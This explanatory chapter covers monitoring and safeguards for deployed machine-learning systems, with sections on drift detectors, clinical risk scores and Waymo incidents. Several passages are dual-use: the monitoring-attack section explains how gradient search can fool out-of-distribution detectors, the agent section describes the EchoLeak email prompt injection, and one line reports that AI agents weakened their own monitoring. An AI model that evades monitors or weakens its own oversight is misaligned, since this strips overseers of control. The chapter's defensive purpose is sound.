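Confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. With two possible answers, scores of 7 and 4 give a confidence of 95%, but so do scores of −2 and −5, although both answers have much less support in the second case. The *energy score* uses the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is about 7.05 for the first pair and −1.95 for the second.

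Other detectors measure distance between features. The developer calculates the average features μₖ of each type of sign and finds how far the new image's features *g*(*x*) are from the nearest average:

$$d(x)=\min_k\sqrt{(g(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(g(x)-\mu_k)}$$

The matrix Σ describes how the features normally vary, so a deviation counts for more in a feature that is usually stable. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a new image is 0.5 away from the average in each. The image is half a standard deviation from the average in the first feature and five in the second, so *d* is about 5.

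Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review dozens of such detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. No detector is best in every setting. In one comparison they cite, which tested five scores on image data, plain confidence did best overall, but no score came first on every dataset and model.

These detectors can flag a single sign that the model has never seen. They can't detect label shift, because each photograph still looks familiar, and they can't detect concept shift. They also have trouble with new signs that resemble old ones, such as an unfamiliar pictogram inside a familiar red triangle. And they may miss errors on normal-looking images when the model has failed to learn a sign that was in its training data.

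An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous, since the recogniser may still read a sign correctly in new lighting. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of the system's safety. They argue that developers have to work out how a missed or false alarm would affect the whole vehicle.

Developers can build the detector from the model's own features or add a separate one. Using the model's features takes little extra computing, but the detector, like the model's head, can't recover a detail that the feature extractor has lost. A separate detector might be an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. It can catch some inputs that a detector built from the model's features would miss, though it may have similar gaps if it learned from the same photographs as the model.

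### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the company's cars process a million inputs a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are unfamiliar. A detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

$$0.95\times1{,}000=950\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.05\times999{,}000=49{,}950$$

It raises 50,900 alarms a day, and only 950 of them (1.9%) are real. In general, if a share π of inputs is unfamiliar and the detector catches a share *s* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

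$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

*f* would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095% for half of the alarms to be real, assuming the detector missed no more unfamiliar inputs than it does now. The table compares three easier ways to improve the result.

| Method | Alarms a day | Real alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 50,900 | 950 | 1.9% |
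| Stricter threshold | 1,599 | 600 | 37.5% |
| A second detector must agree | 3,400 | about 900 | 26.5% |
| One alarm per sign, if at least three of five photographs trigger the detector | about 431 | about 200 | 46% |

With the stricter threshold in this invented example, the detector catches 60% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of familiar ones. The operator gets far fewer false alarms, but the detector misses 400 unfamiliar inputs a day instead of 50.

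The calculation for the second detector assumes that this detector is as good as the original and that the two make errors independently. The last row assumes that the million photographs show 200,000 signs, five times each, and that errors on the five photographs are independent. But mud on a sign could trigger a false alarm in all five. If all five photographs of a sign always gave the same result, the company would get 10,180 alarms, of which 1.9% would be real, as before. It would be better to group photographs of the same sign taken from different cars on different days.

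Even the original detector's daily total of alarms is informative. If the share of unfamiliar inputs doubled, the total would rise by 900, while chance would usually change it by a few hundred. But a week of heavy rain could easily raise or lower the number of false alarms by more than that.

Hospitals that use AI to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also face many false alarms. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that use the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the visits the model flagged involved sepsis. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2% to 4% of the individual scores above the threshold came within the four hours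 before sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts and simulated a rule that suppresses further alerts for eight hours.

### Waiting for the right answers

The most direct check is to compare the model's answers with the truth. Each week, the company can pay people to label a random sample of recent photographs and calculate the model's accuracy. It then needs a rule for telling a real decline from chance. Control charts, which *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* traces to industrial manufacturing, define a normal range. If the usual accuracy is *p* and the sample has *n* photographs, a common choice is

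$$p\pm3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the usual accuracy is 97%, the lower limit is 94.7% for 500 photographs and 96.3% for 5,000, so a fall to 96% would probably go unnoticed in the smaller sample.

This check can detect any kind of shift that lowers accuracy, including concept shift, but it doesn't reveal the cause, and it can't be done until the actual outcomes are known. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) studied four AI systems in everyday use at a large healthcare organisation, where delays in recording outcomes held up this kind of monitoring. Missing inputs and late data gave earlier warning. *Calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, often worsened before the systems became noticeably worse at ranking patients by risk. The study covered only four systems at one organisation, so it is hard to know how common this pattern is.

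The recorded answers can also mislead, because a model's alerts may change what happens next. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* examines this problem for medical treatment. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients who would otherwise fall ill, and treatment prevents illness in half of them. The records will show 50 correct alerts and 50 apparently false ones, and more effective treatment would make the model look even less accurate.

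Automation can remove the correct answers that a system is checked against. If AI reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, the hospital can no longer find errors by comparing the AI's reports with a radiologist's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal. Relying on reports of harm instead would miss many errors, because hospitals report few problems with medical devices.

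### Estimating accuracy without labels

If labels are late or too expensive, the company can estimate accuracy from the inputs and the model's outputs, but each method relies on an assumption. One method is to average the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model that is 90% confident is right 90% of the time, so its average confidence should match its accuracy. This works only if the model stays well calibrated after the shift. In the systems Kopanitsa studied, calibration was often the first thing to deteriorate.

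Another method reuses the labelled reference photographs and gives more weight to those that resemble current conditions:

$$\text{accuracy on }Q\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *w* is how many times as likely a photograph is now as in the reference data. The recogniser from the camera clock example is 99% accurate by day and 90% accurate at night, so if half of winter photographs are night scenes, its estimated accuracy is 94.5%. The method assumes pure covariate shift and a reference sample that covers the new conditions. If fog makes night photographs harder to recognise than before, the estimate will be too high. Under label shift, the company can instead weight the accuracy for each type of sign by that type's new share of all signs.

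A simpler approach uses the size of the drift. Hodge and colleagues describe a method by Aslansefat and colleagues that uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to monitor a model's estimated accuracy and raises an alert if that estimate moves outside set limits. The method works only if a given distance corresponds to about the same loss of accuracy in use as it did during development. A harmless change in brightness, for example, can increase the distance without reducing accuracy.

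The rate at which two models disagree sets a minimum for their average error, with hardly any assumptions. When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on a share *d* of inputs, their average error is at least *d*/2. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet photographs, so their average error had to be at least 25.5%. Their actual error was about 74%, well above that minimum, because the copies often made the same mistakes.

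None of these methods can detect a pure concept shift, in which only the right answers change. The inputs and outputs stay the same, and so does every estimate calculated from them.

### A risk score in use across a national health service

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score called Care Assessment Needs to estimate more than five million veterans' risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a version trained on data from 2016 and deployed in January 2019. They recalculated its scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what happened to the patients. They counted roughly the riskiest tenth as high-risk, as several of the health service's own programmes do.

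| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients who went into hospital or died | 3.76% | 2.97% |
| High-risk patients who went into hospital or died | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |

By 2020 the score produced an estimated 18,288 more false positives than in 2016. Overall accuracy did not change, because most patients are not seriously ill and are correctly left unflagged. The *AUC* also stayed stable. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't.

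Most of the decline occurred because the score flags about 10% of patients however many are at serious risk, and fewer of them went into hospital or died in 2020. The 2016 scores flagged about 48.4% of the patients who went into hospital or died. If the 2020 scores had flagged the same proportion, 14.4% of the high-risk group would have gone into hospital or died, almost exactly the observed figure. Kolla and colleagues also found large changes in 19 inputs, many of them related to clinic visits and hospital stays during the pandemic, but retraining the model without the inputs they suspected did not reduce the drift. The model ranked patients almost as well as before, but a doctor who relied on its flags would have been wrong more often.

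The researchers found the decline in a retrospective analysis that began in January 2023. Monthly checks of overall accuracy or AUC would not have revealed it. A drift test would probably have raised an alarm in 2020 because so many inputs changed, but staff would still have needed outcomes to know which results had worsened.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites without letting it influence patients' care, and noticed a problem within about two weeks. Cancer outcomes weren't available yet, so they checked how many women the system would have recalled for further tests. At the two screening services that ran the sites, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3% of the same women.

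The researchers had set the thresholds using images from around 2016, and the services had since changed some of their machines. The system's AUC was still 0.98, so the researchers kept the model and adjusted the thresholds. Its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at each service. The second service's rate was still well above the researchers' limit of two points more than the human reader's. The comparison with people reading the same images made it unlikely that the system's high recall rate was due to more women having cancer.

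An average over all machines can hide such problems. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested another commercial system on three types of machine, using the same threshold for each. The system flagged 18.6% of mammograms overall, but 23.5% from a Siemens machine and 5.0% from a Philips machine. It caught 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens images and 65.7% on the Philips images, although the Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers.

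Performance doesn't always decline. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports stable AUCs for models of three conditions at two hospitals from 2018 to 2021. This is reassuring about how well the models ranked patients, but it doesn't rule out other problems, since the veterans' score also had a stable AUC. Many hospitals would probably not notice either kind of problem. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift.

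### Can monitoring detect an attack?

An attacker can target the monitor as well as the model. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish attacks that make a classifier give a wrong answer from attacks that fool an out-of-distribution detector. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the detector accepts an input as familiar and 0 if it flags it. A detector that resists small perturbations has to satisfy

$$h(x+\delta)=h(x)\quad\text{for every allowed }\delta$$

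The attacker can search for inputs that the detector misjudges using much the same method as before, following the gradient of the detector's score instead of the classifier's loss. The attacker may want the detector to accept an unfamiliar input or to flag normal ones. False alarms could hide real ones or make the car stop using its recogniser.

Detectors that rely on the model's own calculations are poorly suited to detecting attacks on that model. An attack that pushes the classifier strongly towards a wrong answer also raises its confidence, so a confidence detector may score the altered image as more familiar than the original. Similarly, a distance detector misses an attack that alters an image of one sign until its features match those of another, because those features are close to the average for a familiar sign.

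If the detector is a separate network, an attacker has to find a change that fools both it and the model. This is harder, but researchers have often managed it, so the company should let its testers attack the model and the detector together. Karunanayake and colleagues see advantages in using a single method against both unfamiliar inputs and attacks, because it would be simpler to build and maintain. But an attacker who defeats that method gets past both protections.

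Other forms of monitoring are unlikely to detect a rare attack. One altered sign barely changes the result of a drift test over thousands of photographs, and a random sample taken for labelling would probably miss it, just as random inspection tends to miss poisoned training data.

Monitoring is more useful against attackers who have to experiment on the live system. Hundreds of nearly identical inputs from one account are suspicious even if the model answers each one correctly, and the company may be able to block the account before an attack succeeds. But an attacker who has practised on a public feature extractor needs to send only the finished attack.

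## What can safeguards do when the model is wrong?

Detecting an unfamiliar sign helps a driver only if the car then does something safer than trusting the recogniser. It could leave the speed limit blank, show the limit from its map, or ask the driver. These are *deployment-time safeguards*, measures outside the model that limit harm when it errs. Each relies on an assumption, and the conditions that make the model fail can also make that assumption false.

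| Safeguard | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | The recogniser switches off in heavy snow | The car can tell when it has reached a limit |
| Abstention | The display stays blank if confidence is low | The model is less confident when it is wrong |
| Independent sensor or rule | The car compares the sign with its map | The two sources rarely fail together |
| Handover to a person | A remote operator decides | Somebody is free, reachable and quick enough |
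| Restricted actions | An agent can prepare a payment but not send it | The permitted actions can't do serious harm |
| Gradual release | 1% of cars get version 5 first | Faults show up in those cars |
| Rollback | All cars return to version 4 | Version 4 still works under current conditions |

### Limiting where and when a system runs

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions a system is meant to handle, such as certain countries, road types and weather. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety guarantees may no longer hold outside it. They give the example of a sign detector in a car built for Europe. Switching the detector off in China would prevent errors on Chinese signs, which are outside its domain. But operating limits don't help with a rare European sign, which is inside the domain even if the model has seen too few examples to learn it.

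Operators also have to notice in time that conditions have crossed a limit. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has had trouble with this during floods. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, says that on 20 April 2026 one of its empty cars detected flood water on a 40 mph road but only slowed down. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and temporarily stopped them from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

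A month later, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. The company used National Weather Service alerts to plan its operations, but the car reached the water before the agency issued a flash-flood alert, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo, which had already stopped service in San Antonio, then paused it in Atlanta and three other cities.

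Advance warning did not fully solve the problem either. In November 2026, Waymo tracked a storm approaching San Francisco and reduced its fleet before pausing service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that several cars still caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

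### Refusing to answer

*Abstention* means giving no answer when the model seems too uncertain. The simplest rule is to answer only if the model's confidence is at least some threshold *t*. Raising *t* usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, but it also lowers the share of inputs answered.

Suppose the sign company tests version 4 on 10,000 familiar signs and the model misreads 300. The table shows invented results for four thresholds. The last column adds 200 signs with an unfamiliar pictogram, and the model misreads all of them with over 99% confidence.

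| Minimum confidence | Familiar signs answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Error rate with the 200 unfamiliar signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 300 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 96% | 180 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 80% | 40 | 0.5% | 2.9% |

On familiar signs, the 70% threshold prevents 120 errors and withholds 280 right answers, or about two for every error prevented. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% prevents 50 more errors but withholds 950 more right answers, or 19 for every additional error prevented. The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong speed limit is than a blank display.

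None of these thresholds removes any of the 200 confident errors. A company that chose the 99% threshold using familiar signs would expect an error rate of 0.5% but get 2.9%, almost as high as the model's error rate on familiar signs with no threshold. An attacker can cause the same problem by altering a sign until the model is highly confident in a wrong answer.

Abstention also needs a safe alternative to answering. A driver can manage for a minute without a speed limit on the display, but a driverless car that can't decide whether to cross an intersection may block traffic while it waits.

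### Why a second check adds less than it seems to

The car's map is a useful second source for the speed limit because mud on a sign doesn't affect it, but the map may be out of date, especially at roadworks. If the map and the recogniser disagree, the car still needs a way to choose between them. Simple rules can help, such as rejecting a limit of 10 km/h on an open motorway, but they catch only the errors that somebody thought of in advance.

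The benefit of a second check depends on how often it misses the same bad inputs as the first:

$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=\Pr(\text{first misses})\times\Pr(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$$

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of bad inputs. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of bad inputs get past both, or 25 out of 10,000. If half of what the first check misses also passes the second, 2.5% get past both, or 250 out of 10,000.

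Two checks can miss the same inputs even if they share no components. Suppose a tenth of bad inputs are hard to detect, perhaps because of heavy rain, and each check misses half of these at random but catches all the others. Each check then misses 5% of bad inputs, but both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which is 2.5% of the total. A third check of the same kind would reduce this to 1.25%, while three checks with the same 5% miss rate but fully independent errors would together miss only 0.0125%. A shared feature extractor can increase this overlap.

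Extra checks also stop more good inputs. If each of two checks wrongly rejects 5% of them, the pair may reject up to 10%.

These percentages are less useful against attackers, who look for inputs that pass both checks. If 2.5% of bad inputs get through, an attacker who tries them at random needs about 40 attempts on average to find one. At 0.25%, it takes about 400. The attacker may be able to reuse an input that has worked once.

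### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. If a car is unsure whether to proceed, it can ask a remote operator for confirmation, and it waits for the answer. Many of its cars stopped in traffic that evening.

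According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals on the day of the outage, but a spike in requests for confirmation checks created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing with California's utilities regulator. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion.

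The timing supports Waymo's explanation that the surge in requests caused the delays. If the cars had been unable to recognise dark traffic lights, the problems should have started around noon. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who also thought the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

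But the surge doesn't rule out a recognition problem, because every request came from a car whose confidence was too low to proceed alone. The sun set at around 5 pm, and unlit signals on dark streets may have lowered that confidence. Phone network problems may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted the networks, and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource said that local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. Outsiders can't separate these causes because Waymo treats its detailed data on stops as confidential.

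A backlog of requests can build up quickly. Suppose 70 operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. They can easily handle 100 requests a minute, but if a power cut raises this to 200, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait more than four minutes. These request rates are invented, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles in March 2026. Such a ratio can work well when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once.

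According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing that the same surge delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, including one of 53 minutes. It also describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stalled Waymo blocked its way. Most reports of problems came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides, so stopping the service did not quickly clear the streets.

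Some robotaxis also blocked one another. According to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if operators handle each car as a separate case.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. This should shorten the queue, but it leaves more decisions to the cars, so it is an improvement only if they usually judge intersections with dead lights correctly.

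In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a robotics expert at George Mason University, argued that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman wanted extra permit requirements for large fleets. Since July 2026, a California law has required driverless-car companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

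Heavy traffic after the 4 July fireworks stranded dozens of Waymos in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Marking areas without electricity wouldn't have prevented this, since the traffic lights weren't the problem. A broader safeguard would limit how many cars can enter an area that they may all have to leave at once.

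### Limiting what an agent can do

An AI agent can do harm through any tool it can use, such as an email account or a payment system. One safeguard is *least privilege*, giving the agent only the permissions it needs for its task. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists human approval, ways to undo actions, and sandboxes, which isolate the agent from other systems.

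EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been fixed, allowed a specially written email to make the assistant expose private data without the user doing anything. An attack like this needs an assistant that reads outsiders' messages, has access to private data and can send information out. Removing any one of these abilities would block the attack, even if the model still followed the malicious email's instructions.

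Permissions have to limit combinations of actions as well as single ones. If a customer-service agent can refund up to $100 at a time, an attacker who gets it to make 1,000 refunds can take $100,000. The company could add a daily limit and require a person to approve anything above it. It makes sense to reserve approval for actions that are costly or hard to undo, because people who approve hundreds of harmless requests a day may stop reading them carefully.

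The agent should not be able to change these limits or other safeguards, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own monitoring.

### Releasing an update gradually

Developers can limit the harm from a faulty update by giving it to a few users first. Suppose a fleet of cars makes 100,000 trips a day and an update has a fault that affects one trip in 10,000. If 1% of the fleet gets the update, the fault will occur about once every ten days. By the rule of three used earlier for testing, the developers need about 30,000 trips, or 30 days, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Releasing the update to every car would cause about ten faults on the first day.

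Gradual release is therefore good at limiting harm from common faults, but it can easily miss rare ones. For a fault that affects one trip in a million, the same test would take more than eight years. The first cars also have to meet the relevant conditions, so a trial during the summer holidays would provide little evidence about how they handle school buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some Waymo cars drove on after stopping for school buses, following a software update in August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After the update, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

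Monitoring on the road picked up the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the update had reached most of the fleet. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and released a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. The cars received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November, but caused no collisions. Releasing a fix in stages reduces the risk that it will cause new problems, but it leaves some cars with the old fault for longer.

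A *rollback*, which restores an earlier version, can be faster because the developer already has that version and knows more about it. In this case it would probably have stopped the behaviour, but it would have removed any other improvements in the August update. An old version may also be incompatible with newer maps or sensors, and restoring it can't undo harm already done.

### When a fix causes or misses a fault

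A new version of a model can score better on average and still make new errors. Suppose version 4 of the sign recogniser misreads 300 of 10,000 signs and version 5 misreads 200. Version 5 might have corrected 250 of the old errors and introduced 150 new ones. Drivers who regularly pass those 150 signs would find the new version worse. The company should compare the two versions sign by sign and check whether the new errors are concentrated in certain types of sign or certain conditions.

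An update can also leave part of the original problem unfixed. In May 2026, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

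The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which involved a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November. The June update may have made such incidents rarer, but we can't tell from these counts without knowing how many miles the cars drove on freeways.

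Regulators have to let companies fix faults quickly without letting them release untested changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this for medical AI with *predetermined change control plans*. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change to an authorised device. With such a plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new application if it follows the plan.

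The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a breast-screening system, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of machine. The protocol could require the updated system to catch at least 90% of cancers on each type of machine, old or new, so that an improvement on one couldn't hide a decline on another.

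Such a plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresees, so fixing an unexpected fault may still require a new review. The tests also have to check more than the part the manufacturer means to change. Waymo's August update changed how its software predicted other road users' behaviour, and a test limited to the accuracy of those predictions could have missed the update's effect on driving around school buses.
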